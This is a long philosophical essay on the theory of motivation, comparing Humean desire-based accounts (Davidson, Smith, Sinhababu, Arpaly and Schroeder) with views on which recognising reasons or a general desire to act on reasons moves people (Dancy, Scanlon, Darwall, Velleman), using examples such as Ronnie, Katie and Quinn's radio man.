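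Dancy's reply addresses why an agent acted, but not why one agent acted and another didn't. When a match lights, the striking explains it, and the oxygen in the room is just a condition. But if we strike two matches and only one lights, because the other is in a sealed jar without air, the oxygen explains the difference. Similarly, "Katie needed help" may fully explain why Ronnie got up without explaining why he did and Bradley didn't. Suppose the enabling condition is that Ronnie cares about Katie. Dancy would say that his caring enables her need to move him, and a Humean would say that it is part of what moves him. Since some Humeans also treat the desire as a background condition that the agent need not think about, it is hard to find anything they and Dancy disagree about except how to use the word "explain".

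A clearer disagreement is about where new motivation can come from. Sinhababu defends a version of the Humean theory on which reasoning can change someone's desires only if a desire was already among the premises. Suppose Ronnie tells Bradley more about Katie's situation and Bradley eventually gets up. A defender of the sufficiency view can say that coming to see a reason gave Bradley a motivation he had lacked. Sinhababu has to find a desire Bradley already had, perhaps that people he knows should not suffer, which the new information engaged. If nothing else Bradley had done showed any trace of such a desire, that would be some evidence for the sufficiency view.

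### What the word "rational" adds

Scanlon and Korsgaard say that recognising a reason moves a rational agent, but this explains nothing if "rational" just means being moved by recognised reasons. Pigden accuses Foot of something similar, because she says in her later work that a gangster who is unmoved by considerations about what is good for human beings is to that extent not really rational. He compares winning the argument this way to theft rather than honest toil. He thinks a callous man may be deplorable even if nothing is wrong with his reasoning.

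Gregory raises a different difficulty for claims of this form. Even if it is true, and not just by definition, that rational people have some motivation to do what they judge they ought to do, it doesn't follow that the judgement produces the motivation unaided. The two might go together because all rational people have some independent desire through which their judgements motivate them. Nagel came close to saying this himself when he wrote of general desires that "embody our acceptance" of the principles of practical reason. Piper objects that even on a charitable reading this concedes far too much to the Humean.

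But citing a capacity can explain something. If a woman in Lisbon understands an English road sign and her brother doesn't, we can explain the difference by saying that she can read English. We can test this with other signs and use it to predict whether she will understand an English newspaper. An agent's rationality could explain her response in the same way if we had evidence of it apart from that response. Someone who drops a belief when the evidence turns against it, and gives up a plan to go shopping when she learns that the shop has closed, shows a general ability to respond to reasons as she sees them. Humeans must meet the same standard, because "He wanted to help" only labels what he did if the only evidence for the desire is that he helped.

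If Bradley stays in his chair because he responds poorly to reasons, he should also respond poorly in other parts of his life. If he stays because he doesn't care about Katie, his failures should mostly involve her or people like her. The second pattern seems fairly common. A man may save carefully for his retirement, keep his appointments and change his mind when he is wrong, yet be indifferent to his neighbours. It would be strange to explain his indifference by a general lack of rationality.

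Scanlon can instead say that the man is perfectly rational but doesn't see his neighbours' needs as reasons, and so has nothing to respond to. We then have to ask why he doesn't see them that way. He may believe, wrongly, that his neighbours brought their troubles on themselves, or he may never have paid attention to them. But it may also be that he doesn't care about them, and that people who don't care about someone rarely see her needs as reasons to act. In that case recognising a reason might be enough to move him, but whether he recognised it would depend on what he already cared about.

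## The view that each response needs a desire of its own

On the specific-desire view, Ronnie helps Katie because he wants something that helping would bring about, such as her being all right. Bradley hears the same news and stays in his chair because he has no such desire, or because a stronger one keeps him there. Without awareness, Ronnie would not know there was anything to do, but awareness moves him only through something he already wants. This is the most familiar form of the Humean theory. It requires no general wish to do whatever there is reason to do, since a specific desire is enough, as when the traveller runs because he wants to catch his flight.

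### Davidson's primary reason

Modern versions of the view mostly begin with Donald Davidson's paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that giving a person's reason for acting made sense of the action without naming its cause. Davidson argued that it also names the cause. He called this reason a primary reason, and it consists of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and her belief that what she is doing, under a certain description, has that property. He deliberately used "pro attitude" broadly, to cover cravings and urges as well as moral views and long-term goals.

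In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Flipping it also alerts a prowler outside, but the man has no primary reason to do that, since he doesn't know that anyone is there. His desire to turn on the light and his belief that flipping the switch will do so make sense of his action only when we describe it as turning on the light.

An example supports the claim that the pair of desire and belief must also cause the action. Suppose a woman visits her rich aunt. She wants to cheer her aunt up and also wants a place in the will. Either desire, with the belief that visiting would help satisfy it, would make sense of the visit. If she went only to cheer her aunt up, something must make that true, and the natural suggestion is that only the first desire and its accompanying belief caused the visit. This is a good reason to think that motivating states are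 causes, but not that they have to include desires, because a defender of the sufficiency view can say that one of her beliefs caused the visit and another didn't.

Davidson saw that when someone acts for a reason, their desire and belief must cause the action in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on the end of his rope, and who believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go for a reason. Davidson said that he did not know how to specify the right kind of causation. Anyone who thinks that beliefs alone cause actions has the same difficulty.

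### Smith's argument from goals

Michael Smith tried to show that a desire must be among the causes. His argument, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), uses "motivating reason" for the state of mind that explains an action, and not, as above, for the consideration the agent acts on. It has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
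3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

The first premise rests on how reasons explain actions. We understand why the traveller ran when we know that he was trying to reach the terminal in time. The second premise applies the contrast in direction of fit, because the fact that he is not yet at the terminal gives him no cause to drop the goal. To support the third, Smith explained this contrast by what states of mind tend to do. When a person perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose her to bring it about. On this account, a desire need not feel like anything.

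Opponents mostly resist the third premise. Those who accept besires think that one state can meet both descriptions, and Dancy can accept all three premises and still hold that the desire is only the state of being motivated by one's beliefs. More importantly, the argument shows at most that a desire is present when somebody acts, which Nagel had already granted. Smith himself thinks that desires can come from beliefs. On his view, a rational person who comes to believe that she would want something if she were fully rational may acquire the desire through that belief alone. Neil Sinhababu, who wants a stronger theory, jokingly accuses Smith of betraying Hume to the Kantians. The best-known argument for the Humean theory is therefore compatible with the claim that awareness of a reason can move people who previously wanted nothing relevant.

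### What the Humean has to add

Smith's conclusion also revives the worry about triviality, since even a cold sense of duty passes his test for a desire. G. F. Schueler developed this objection in *Desire* (1995). His "pro attitudes" and "desires proper" correspond roughly to the broad and narrow senses of "desire". A father who goes to a dull school meeting out of duty has a pro attitude towards going but no desire proper to go. Schueler suspected Humeans of using the broad sense to defend their theory and the narrow one to make it interesting. Some philosophers make the same distinction without his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several who hold that "true desires" are only one of the states that can start an action.

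To escape the objection, a Humean has to say what desires do besides moving people, so that we can check whether the father has one. Sinhababu (2009) does this in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. On this account, desires also cause pleasure when the desired thing comes to seem likelier or the person vividly imagines it, and displeasure in the opposite case. They draw attention to whatever the person associates with their object, and they grow stronger in the presence of vivid images. A hungry person will eat if she can, but she will also be glad to hear that lunch is coming, notice the pie before the wood grain of the table, and find the smell of the pie hard to bear.

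The last feature of desire that Sinhababu describes matters most for the father. Desires come in two "flavours". Positive desires bring delight when things go well and disappointment when they don't, while aversions bring relief and anxiety. A man who sees a swarm of bees and moves his chair away feels anxious and then relieved, not disappointed. In ordinary English we often use "want" only for the positive kind, so people can truthfully say that they have no desire to do what they are doing.

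Scanlon's example of this is a person who has to give a friend unwelcome news. On Sinhababu's account, she is averse both to upsetting her friend and to leaving him in ignorance, and she acts on the stronger aversion. Cassidy, who did not feel like going to dinner but had promised, presumably has an aversion to breaking her word. If so, she would worry if her train were late and relax if her host cancelled. A person who kept a promise without any tendency to worry about breaking it, or to feel relieved at having kept it, would be a counterexample. The theory is therefore not trivial, but it has become a claim about human psychology that evidence could overturn. Sinhababu accepts this. He defends the theory only for human beings and thinks other possible creatures might work differently.

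An opponent might reply that the belief that one has promised could produce the worry and the relief as well as the action. Sinhababu answers that this gives beliefs all the effects of desires, and so uses two kinds of state to explain what one kind can explain. Everyone already accepts desires, because nobody can explain hunger, thirst or lust without them, so it is simpler to explain promise-keeping by desires too.

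*Neil Sinhababu* (2017), a set of critical notes for a discussion of his work in Budapest, points out that a theory with few kinds of mental state may need very complicated explanations of particular cases. It adds that it is not obvious why having fewer kinds of mental state should always matter more than having simpler explanations. Other Humeans are less strict than Sinhababu. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing *Humean Nature* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks that blind habit, some emotional responses and some intentions can also move people without being desires.

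### Two theses and some arithmetic

Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, states the theory of his 2017 book as two theses. The first is that a person is motivated to do something if and only if she desires some end and believes that doing it would make that end more likely. The second is that reasoning gives her a new desire if and only if it combines a desire she already has with a belief that getting the newly desired thing would make what she already desires more likely. Reasoning can remove a desire only by breaking up such a combination, as when Ronnie stops wanting to go out tonight after learning that the party is next week.

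The first thesis has a small complication. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, left open whether a woman who simply wants to move her hand also needs a belief that by moving her hand she will move it, because it is hard to imagine anyone without that belief and so hard to test whether it does anything. The second thesis is more controversial. It rules out Smith's way of getting desires from beliefs, and it rules out Nagel's motivated desires unless some earlier desire produced them.

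To predict what someone will do, we also need to know how strongly each desire motivates them. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, calculates a desire's motivational force by multiplying its strength by how much the person thinks the action would raise the probability of satisfying the desire. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, adds these forces across all the desires that bear on the action, counting those against it as negative.

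Suppose Ronnie's desire to dance has a strength of 10, in units that matter only for comparison, and his desire for a good night's sleep has a strength of 12. He thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of dancing if he stays home and an 85 per cent chance if he goes. Going therefore raises the probability by 0.8, and the force in favour is 10 × 0.8 = 8. He also thinks going would lower his chance of sleeping well from 90 to 40 per cent, so the force against is 12 × 0.5 = 6. He goes, even though he wants sleep more than dancing. The table shows how his choice could change.

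| What Ronnie believes or imagines | Force for going | Force against | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% chance of dancing if he goes | 10 × 0.80 = 8 | 12 × 0.50 = 6 | Goes |
| The band may cancel: 50% chance of dancing | 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 | 6 | Stays in |
| The band may cancel, but a friend sends a film of last week's dancing | 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 6 | Goes |

In the second row, a change in belief alone reverses what Ronnie does. This is how Humeans explain why new information changes what people do. In the third row, the film makes the dancing vivid, which in this example increases the force of his desire to dance by half. Ronnie does not do these sums himself. If he needs a bus to reach the party, he will also want to catch the bus, but Sinhababu warns against counting that desire separately, because its force comes entirely from his desire to dance.

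The rule explains well why people attempt long shots. A person may sensibly pay a dollar for a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars without believing she will win. A basketball player who throws from behind the halfway line in the last second intends to score, although he expects to miss. If motivation required believing that one's action would succeed, neither could act.

It is less clear what the 10 and the 12 measure. The Budapest notes criticise Sinhababu for using strength to define every other feature of desire while hardly explaining strength itself. If strength is supposed to explain why one desire moves someone more than another, it cannot simply be the tendency to move her. He can answer that strength also shows in how pleased she is and how often her attention returns to a thing, which gives us several ways to estimate it, but this works only if the estimates agree. Arpaly doubts that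 they do, because a person can love to daydream about something and still refuse to make it happen, even if she were paid any amount and were sure that nobody would find out. If a man takes intense pleasure in imagining revenge but would do nothing to get it, then either a strong aversion is holding him back or no single quantity explains both facts. The first explanation will often be right, but a Humean who always gives it makes the theory very hard to test.

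### From the end to the means

Nagel found even the simplest case puzzling. Thirst might make a person drink, but why should it make him put a coin in a slot? Adding a belief about vending machines does not seem to solve the puzzle, because we still have to explain how the belief and the thirst combine.

Sinhababu uses attention to explain how a desire and a belief about means produce a desire for the means. A thirsty man notices taps and vending machines because he associates them with drinking. Once his desire has brought to mind the belief that a machine would provide a drink, the two produce a desire to use it. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, argues that this explanation is incomplete. Saying that magnets snap together whenever they are close enough doesn't explain why magnets do this and eggs don't. Likewise, attention brings the desire and the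 belief together but doesn't explain why they then produce a desire for the means.

King also asks which of these mental steps count as reasoning. People slide from wanting something to be true to believing it about as quickly as they draw inferences, but wishful thinking isn't reasoning. A purely psychological theory can't exclude it for breaking the rules of good thinking, because the theory has no such rules. This matters for Sinhababu's second thesis, which concerns desires that come from reasoning. If someone acquires a desire from beliefs alone, Sinhababu could save the thesis by denying that the process was reasoning, so he needs an independent way to tell whether it was.

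Stephen Finlay thinks a better answer to Nagel's question lies in what a desire is. *Motivation to the Means* begins by explaining why philosophers find the question hard. They can easily suggest mechanisms. The desire for the end might simply spread to the means, it might produce a second desire, or evolution might have given us a standing desire to take the means to our ends. Nagel and Korsgaard want more than a mechanism, because any mechanism might have been different. There could be creatures who fully understand that coins produce drinks and want a drink, but feel no pull towards the coin, or feel drawn to whatever would prevent them from getting the drink. If only luck makes us different from them, we seem to lose the idea that people take the means because it makes sense to.

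Davidson had a partial reply. The man who flips the switch wants to turn on the light, and flipping the switch *is* turning on the light, so his means and his end are the same action. Finlay points out that this works only where the desired thing is an action. Someone who wants the watch in the shop window usually wants to own it, and buying it is merely a way to become the owner. Fans who want the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series want something that does not involve them at all.

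Finlay develops the reply to Korsgaard that desiring an end already includes some motivation towards the means. He argues that to desire an end is to be motivated to bring it about, and that to be motivated in this way is to engage in mental activity aimed at that end. On this account, Korsgaard's strange creatures are impossible as described, because a creature that believed a coin would get it a drink but had no tendency at all towards the coin would not want the drink. Korsgaard's patient, who is too terrified to arrange his operation, must still have some motivation to arrange it, which his fear outweighs. This seems true of most terrified patients.

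Harry wants Paula to fall in love with him without his doing anything about it. His case does not refute the claim about means, because he believes that any step he took would spoil the result, and so he believes nothing to be a means to it. The case is a greater problem for the analysis behind that claim, on which desiring consists in mental activity aimed at bringing the end about. It is hard to say what Harry's activity is, and the same goes for people who want it not to have rained yesterday. Finlay might class these as wishes, or he might restrict the analysis to desires of the sort that move people to act, which is enough to answer Nagel.

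However, it does not favour the specific-desire view over every rival. If Finlay is right, a Humean can explain why a thirsty person puts coins in a drinks machine without positing a separate faculty of reason. This leaves open whether something other than a prior desire could give a person the end.

### Desires that stay in the background

Critics often complain that the view makes people sound self-absorbed. A man who helped Katie while thinking about satisfying his own desire that she be well would be rather unpleasant.

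Mark Schroeder's notion of a background condition, which he defends in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), removes most of this complaint, because it lets Ronnie think about the dancing and not about his own wants. Such a condition is like a theatre's practice of selling tickets. A ticket entitles its holder to a seat because of that practice, but the practice is not part of the ticket or something the holder has to show at the door. Schroeder developed the idea to defend a view about what reasons there are, but a Humean about motivation can also treat Ronnie's desire to dance as a background condition.

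This requires a break with Davidson, for whom the desire was half of the reason. Sinhababu welcomes the break, calling Davidson's view an advance in 1963 that philosophy has since improved on. The Budapest notes object that if only desires and beliefs cause actions, and these are not reasons, then reasons do not explain why people act, which is what Davidson most wanted them to do. Finlay's answer is that when we say a reason moved someone, we can mean partly that her awareness of it caused her to act. Her state of mind and the thing she had in mind both move her, in different but related ways. So we can say both that the dancing drew Ronnie to the party and that his desire and belief got him there.

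Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) builds a theory of this kind around intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Ronnie wants to find his shoes only because he wants to dance, but he may want to dance for no further end. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people act for reasons when their desires and beliefs cause an action precisely because those attitudes make sense of it. This excludes Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened because he was horrified by what he was thinking, not because his thoughts made sense of letting go. The phrase "precisely because" partly names the right kind of causation without describing it, but it does identify what went wrong in the climber's case.

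Their account of intrinsic desires also bears on the worry about triviality. Timothy Schroeder had argued that to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward, in the sense neuroscientists use when they describe the reward system that shapes what an animal learns to do. Motivation, pleasure and patterns of attention are normal effects of this state, but any of them may be missing in a particular case. A man can want the square root of 2 to be rational, for example, though he can do nothing about it. If this is right, a desire is a real state of the brain, distinct from its usual effects, and whether that state is at work whenever people act is an open question.

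Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that people must be able to respond to reasons without first deliberating about them. Deliberating is itself something people do, often for good reasons. If one had to deliberate before acting for a reason, one would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and could never begin. An intrinsic desire can start the process because the agent does not have to reason her way into using it. The argument counts against anyone who puts deliberation before every response, but not against McDowell, whose kind person sees what to do without deliberating.

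### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), imagined a man who is disposed to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. The man does not want to hear music or the news, he does not dislike silence, and he sees nothing good about radios being on.

The man in Quinn's example has a desire by Smith's test, because his state persists when he perceives that a radio is off and disposes him to turn it on. He also believes that turning the knob will do this, so he has both parts of Davidson's primary reason. But his behaviour makes no sense, even to him, and knowing about the disposition does not help. Quinn concluded that a mere disposition to bring something about cannot make it reasonable to do so, and that the man lacks any thought of the action as good in some way. Quinn was criticising a view about rationality, but the case also matters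 for motivation, because an account of why people act should show how their responses make sense to them.

On Sinhababu's richer account of desire, unlike Smith's, the radio man has no desire, because in Quinn's description he is not pleased at the thought of a radio playing, would not be upset to find a broken one, and his eye does not go to the radio when he enters a room. Sinhababu holds that purely compulsive behaviour without this emotional side is not intentional action, and on that view the man is closer to someone with a tic. The Humean can then agree with Quinn that the disposition explains the man's movements but does not make sense of them.

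If we add the missing features, the man becomes much less strange. He loves it when radios are on, looks forward to finding one, and gets depressed when a radio is silent. He now resembles a trainspotter, whose enthusiasm other people can understand even if they don't share it. Quinn's followers will say that this helps only because enjoyment is a recognisable good, so the man now sees something good in what he does. A Humean will say that he enjoys having radios on because he wants them on, and that Ronnie has no better answer when asked what is so good about dancing.

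The case is harder for the Humean if silent radios make the man anxious, turning them on brings relief, and he thinks his behaviour is idiotic. He shows all the signs of an aversion, and Sinhababu would count what he does as genuine action, however alienated from it he feels. Perhaps he acts to stop the anxiety, which does make sense. But if he just finds himself driven, the pleasures and displeasures of desire have not made his action intelligible to him. This suggests that Sinhababu has described what moves people better than he has described what it is for a response to make sense.

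### Deliberation without an apparent desire

If every response needs a desire of its own, people who reason their way to a new concern must have had a relevant desire beforehand. Darwall describes a student, Roberta, who grew up comfortably in a small town with only a vague idea that there was suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South who face lung disease, low wages and violent employers. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that any desire she now has came from it. If she had wanted to relieve suffering all along, it is hard to explain why she had never looked for any to relieve.

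Sinhababu replies that the shock is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel dismay when they learn that something they care about is going badly, and the film would not have upset Roberta if she had not cared whether people suffered. She wanted people not to suffer, rather than wanting to relieve suffering herself, so she did not welcome the workers' misery as an opportunity. The desire had been dormant because nothing in her town activated it. Similarly, a man may strongly want his mother to be safe but hardly ever think about it, because he has no reason to think she is in danger. Sinhababu adds a second viewer, Pinkerton, who takes in every detail just as vividly but despises working-class people and leaves hoping for a summer job with the management.

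Arpaly finds this reply convincing, and compares Roberta to someone who reads about compound interest, panics and starts to save. Nobody would infer that this person had been indifferent to poverty in old age. The reply is persuasive about most people like Roberta, but it assumes that her dismay must come from an earlier desire, when a new concern might bring its own distress. A defender of Darwall could say that the film taught Roberta to care and that her shock was what beginning to care felt like. To decide between the two accounts, we would need evidence from before the film, such as whether she had winced at a classmate's injury. Most people in her position would show such signs, which supports Sinhababu's account of them, but his view remains vulnerable to a single well-documented exception.

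A different challenge comes from decisions in which a person seems to set aside what she wants. Scanlon's example is the head of a philosophy department who has a personal stake in a decision, such as whether to hire a friend. He treats his own interest as irrelevant, rather than as outweighed by the department's. Scanlon thinks that Humeans cannot describe this, since on their view deliberation is fundamentally a contest of strength between desires. He argues that it would not help to credit the man with a further desire that his personal interests not influence him, because this would be just one more desire in conflict with the others and could not have the authority to rule them out.

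Sinhababu credits him with this further desire, or more precisely with an aversion to letting private interests decide official business, but denies that the aversion needs authority. The man knows himself well enough to know that he will not act on the private interest. People see an option they know they won't take as unavailable, and they do not weigh what they cannot have. If someone offered your family 100 dollars on condition that you jump from a fourth-floor window, you would refuse without weighing the money against your life. You would barely feel your strong desire to live, because you would never picture the fall.

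This explains why people who are used to being scrupulous stay calm. It is less convincing for someone on her first day as head of department. She has no record to rely on and may suspect that she is easily tempted, yet she can set her friend's interests aside from the start because she thinks they have no bearing on the appointment. Thinking that a consideration is irrelevant is different from thinking that one could not act on it. A man who is terrified of flying doesn't weigh up holidays in Australia, but he may still think the beaches are an excellent reason to go. Sinhababu can say that the new head's desire to choose well for the department directs her attention to the candidates' merits and away from her friend. That plausibly explains what she attends to, but it leaves out her judgement that the friendship doesn't count, which he regards as true to her experience but as playing no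 causal role.

The Budapest notes offer Humeans a simpler account without the second-order desire, in which the department's interests outweigh the private one so heavily that the head of department never considers it. This works when the private interest is trivial, but not when he is painfully aware of how much the job would mean to his friend.

Sinhababu uses the same device for people who seem to choose their reasons. Kieran Setiya describes an author who could write a book for satisfaction or for a kind of immortality, and who says the choice between these reasons is up to him. On Sinhababu's account, the author can make satisfaction his reason only if a strong desire not to write for immortality blocks his desire for immortality. He also needs to know himself fairly well. Otherwise he may write for immortality while believing that he writes for satisfaction, which many people would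 find realistic.

Schueler's case against the Humean is broader than Scanlon's. When the father decides whether to go to the school meeting, he asks what there is to be said for going. He also considers that he would rather stay at home, and he may decide that this matters little. Schueler thinks this is hard to understand if the father's desires are forces that settle the matter by their strength, because his reflection would then seem to have no effect on the outcome. Sinhababu's general reply is that desire shapes the father's reflection throughout, by directing his attention to certain facts and making some of them pleasant or painful to think about. The father can then consider his preference for staying at home as a fact about himself while also feeling its pull.

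This is a reasonable picture of the father's thinking, but it requires him to have a desire that favours the meeting. He might care about his daughter's school. He might also go just because he thinks he ought to, and Sinhababu then has to say that he is averse to doing wrong or to leaving his obligations unmet. Humeans are entitled to count this aversion as a desire, but it isn't specific to this response, since it would move him just as readily to repay a loan or visit a sick colleague.

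## The view that one general desire connects all reasons to action

On the general-desire view, everyone who acts for reasons has a standing desire to do what there is reason to do. This desire is even broader than the father's aversion to leaving his obligations unmet. Ronnie helps Katie because he has this desire and sees that her need is a reason to help. He goes to the party because he has the same desire and sees the dancing as a reason to go.

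### What one standing desire can explain

Suppose a trusted friend phones a woman at work and says she has a very good reason to go home at once, but he can't tell her what it is. She picks up her coat and leaves. A general desire to do what there is reason to do would explain this, since her friend has told her only that there is a reason. On the specific-desire view, she must have learned something that bears on a particular thing she wants. A defender of that view might say that she imagines a fire or a sick child, or that she trusts her friend to know what she cares about. Either could be true, but it seems simpler to say that she left because she thought she had a reason to.

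The view can also explain how people act on reasons that serve no particular desire they already had. A man who has never cared about languages reads an argument that people have reason to record the ones that are dying out. He accepts it and sends money to an archive. Sinhababu would have to find an earlier desire that the argument engaged, perhaps a liking for variety. A general-desire theorist can say that the man already wanted to do whatever there was reason to do, and has learned of one more such thing. This explanation is consistent with Sinhababu's rule that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones. If the man later decides that the argument was bad, sending money no longer serves his desire and he stops.

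A Humean who adopts this view can still hold that belief alone never moves anyone, while allowing that any reason a person recognises can move her. The view requires people to think of facts as reasons, but the traveller may run without doing so. Its defenders also need grounds for saying that everybody has the general desire.

### Velleman on the agent's part in action

The American philosopher David Velleman offered a version of this view in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992). On Davidson's account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Velleman objected that the person seems to do nothing in this account, and he called this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

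Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him into increasingly sharp replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting he had unconsciously resolved to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies hurtful. His desires caused the quarrel, and not by the sort of accident that makes Davidson's climber loosen his grip. Yet he would naturally say that his resentment was speaking, not he.

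Harry Frankfurt had tried to explain an agent's participation in his own actions through second-order desires. On his account, an addict who hates his craving may be a bystander to it because he doesn't want it to move him. Gary Watson suggested that the agent's values matter instead. Velleman objected that people can be alienated from their second-order desires and values too. A man may come to regard his wish to be free of some appetite, or the value he places on self-denial, as a leftover from a strict upbringing.

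Velleman therefore looked for a motive that people cannot detach themselves from while remaining agents, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can ask whether she should act on her anger, her ambition or her values. If she asks whether she should act on her desire to follow reasons, she is looking for a reason, so that desire is already motivating her question. She could get rid of it only by ceasing to consider what to do.

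The desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its force to whichever motive seems to offer the better reasons. Suppose Cassidy's liking for her acquaintance pulls her towards dinner with a force of 4, and her wish to stay on the sofa pulls the other way with a force of 6. With only these two motives, she would stay in. But she judges that the reasons favour going, so her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 3 to the pull towards dinner, and she goes, by 7 to 6. People would say that Cassidy threw her weight behind going. On Velleman's account, throwing one's weight behind a motive consists in this desire adding its force to that motive.

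A desire to act in accordance with reasons could be a desire to act on some reason or other, or a desire to act on the best reasons. The first can't determine whether someone stays on the sofa or has dinner, because there is some reason to do each. The second could, but people can apparently lose it and still act. Someone in despair may stop caring what would be best but continue to smoke, answer the phone and feed the cat. Velleman needs a desire that no agent can lack and that also determines which option an agent takes, and he hasn't shown that any desire does both.

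*Agency and Alienation* rejects the problem itself. It traces the problem to a picture in which states of mind cause behaviour and the philosopher then has to find the person among them. It proposes instead that we recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. If that is right, nothing needs to play the agent's part, and Velleman loses his reason for crediting everyone with the general desire. People might still have this desire, but we would need other evidence for it.

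### From a desire to an aim

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, raises a different problem with wanting only to do what reasons favour, whatever they might be. He compares a person with this desire to someone hunting for a thing described only as "the quarry", or playing a game whose only object is "winning". A game needs some other description of what counts as a win, such as checkmate. Likewise, Velleman thinks, a reason is something that justifies an action, and justifying an action means showing that it meets a standard of correctness. Until we say what that standard is, nothing counts as a reason and the desire has no object.

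Philosophers who think, as Scanlon does, that "counting in favour" is a basic notion will deny that reasons need a standard of this kind. The man who sends money to the archive also seems able to recognise reasons one at a time without any single test for them. The argument is stronger against the hope that the general desire could explain which facts people respond to, because that desire can only pass on motivation to reasons they can already recognise.

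Velleman's own solution is to look for a definite aim and to make having it part of what it is to act. Such an aim differs from an ordinary desire, which an agent can lose without being any less an agent, as when a stamp collector loses interest in stamps. A chess player who gives up the object of the game has stopped playing chess. She may hope to lose, perhaps because her opponent is a sensitive eight-year-old, but to lose at chess she must still make moves in pursuit of that object, however half-heartedly, rather than just push the pieces around.

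To find the aim that makes someone an agent, Velleman compares two catches. In the first, a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you fully realise it is falling. In the second, an older child picks up the glass with a smirk and calls "Here, catch!" Your hand moves to save the glass both times, so having a goal doesn't explain why only the second catch is a full action. Velleman thinks the difference is conscious control. He compares action to managed work, which consists of the work itself and the further activity of directing it.

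On his account, that control comes from an inclination to be in conscious control of what one does next. It works in stages:

1. You want to save the glass and believe that you could do so by reaching out.
2. The inclination to be in control holds you back until you have accepted that you will reach out.
3. Once you accept this, reaching out is what would put your awareness in charge, so the same inclination now adds its force to your wish to save the glass.
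4. You reach out because you know that you are going to, and you know it without having to watch your hand.

Velleman calls this aim "subagential", meaning that it belongs to the processes that make someone an agent and isn't one of the ends she sets herself. (He thinks that belief similarly aims at truth, whether or not the believer cares about truth.)

In Velleman's later book *How We Get Along* (2009), the aim is self-understanding. *Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014) discusses this version. A bereaved person may simply weep, or she may have a good cry. In a good cry, she is guided by an idea of what crying is and may reach for tissues or cry aloud because that fits the idea. Velleman counts her crying as an action only in the second case, because she is then trying to do something that makes sense. For him, an action makes sense if she can understand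 it as the effect of her motives, habits and character, even if it isn't right or appropriate.

Helping Katie makes sense for Ronnie, who cares about her, but staying in his chair may make equally good sense for Bradley, who doesn't. The aim of self-understanding therefore tends to lead people back to the particular things they already care about, which makes it harder for the general-desire view to explain why the man who never cared about languages sends his money. Perhaps he thinks of himself as someone who acts on arguments he accepts. If he doesn't, it might make more sense for him to agree with the argument and do nothing.

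In the symposium's opening paper, Phil Clark argues that even if every action aims at making sense, it doesn't follow that all agents share a motive. Anyone who searches for her keys must want to find her keys, and anyone who searches for your dog must want to find your dog, but there need be nothing that all searchers want to find. Some people may also have a general desire to find something or other, and might track down the world's largest frying pan just to satisfy it, but most searchers don't need this desire.

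Clark applies this to someone who is making shrimp Alfredo and sighing over the stove without noticing. If Velleman is right, the cook is trying to make the dish in a way that makes sense. But he isn't thereby trying to sigh in a way that makes sense, and he may have no wish to understand himself in general. This seems correct, and it matters because the general-desire view needs a single motive that gives rise to the particular ones. Clark suggests that Velleman could appeal to another of his claims, that human beings can't help seeking to understand themselves except when they are asleep, daydreaming or lost in an activity. That might be enough to explain how actual people behave, but it would need psychological evidence, some of which Velleman tries to supply.

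Philosophers call theories of this sort constitutivist. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, explains that they derive the authority of norms from features that make something an agent. David Enoch objects that someone might be content to be a "shmagent", a creature like an agent but without the special aim. Enoch is questioning whether the aim gives anyone a reason, but his example also bears on motivation. If a shmagent could hear that a friend was ill, believe that this was a reason to visit, and go, then people don't need the aim to get from recognising a reason to acting on it. Velleman would say that the visit fell short of full-blooded action, but even if it did, it would still be a response to a recognised reason. Leffler finds the leading constitutivists' assumptions about agency implausible and builds a constitutivism on a Humean theory of agency instead.

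### The desire to be moral

Externalists about judgement can also appeal to a general desire, because they need something besides the judgement itself to explain why moral judgements usually move people. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999), appeals to a desire to be moral. This desire wouldn't motivate Ronnie to go dancing, but it links moral judgements to motivation, as the broader desire does for reasons of every kind. It also explains why two people may agree that famine relief is a duty but only one donates, since the other may care much less about being moral.

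Michael Smith objects that this view gives good people the wrong motive. In *The Moral Problem* he imagines arguing about how to vote. He starts out believing that he ought to vote for the libertarians and is motivated to do so. His opponent then convinces him to bring his judgement round to the social democrats, by persuading him that his values were fundamentally mistaken rather than that the social democrats would better promote them. If he is a good and strong-willed person, his motivation will change along with his judgement, and Smith asks what could explain this.

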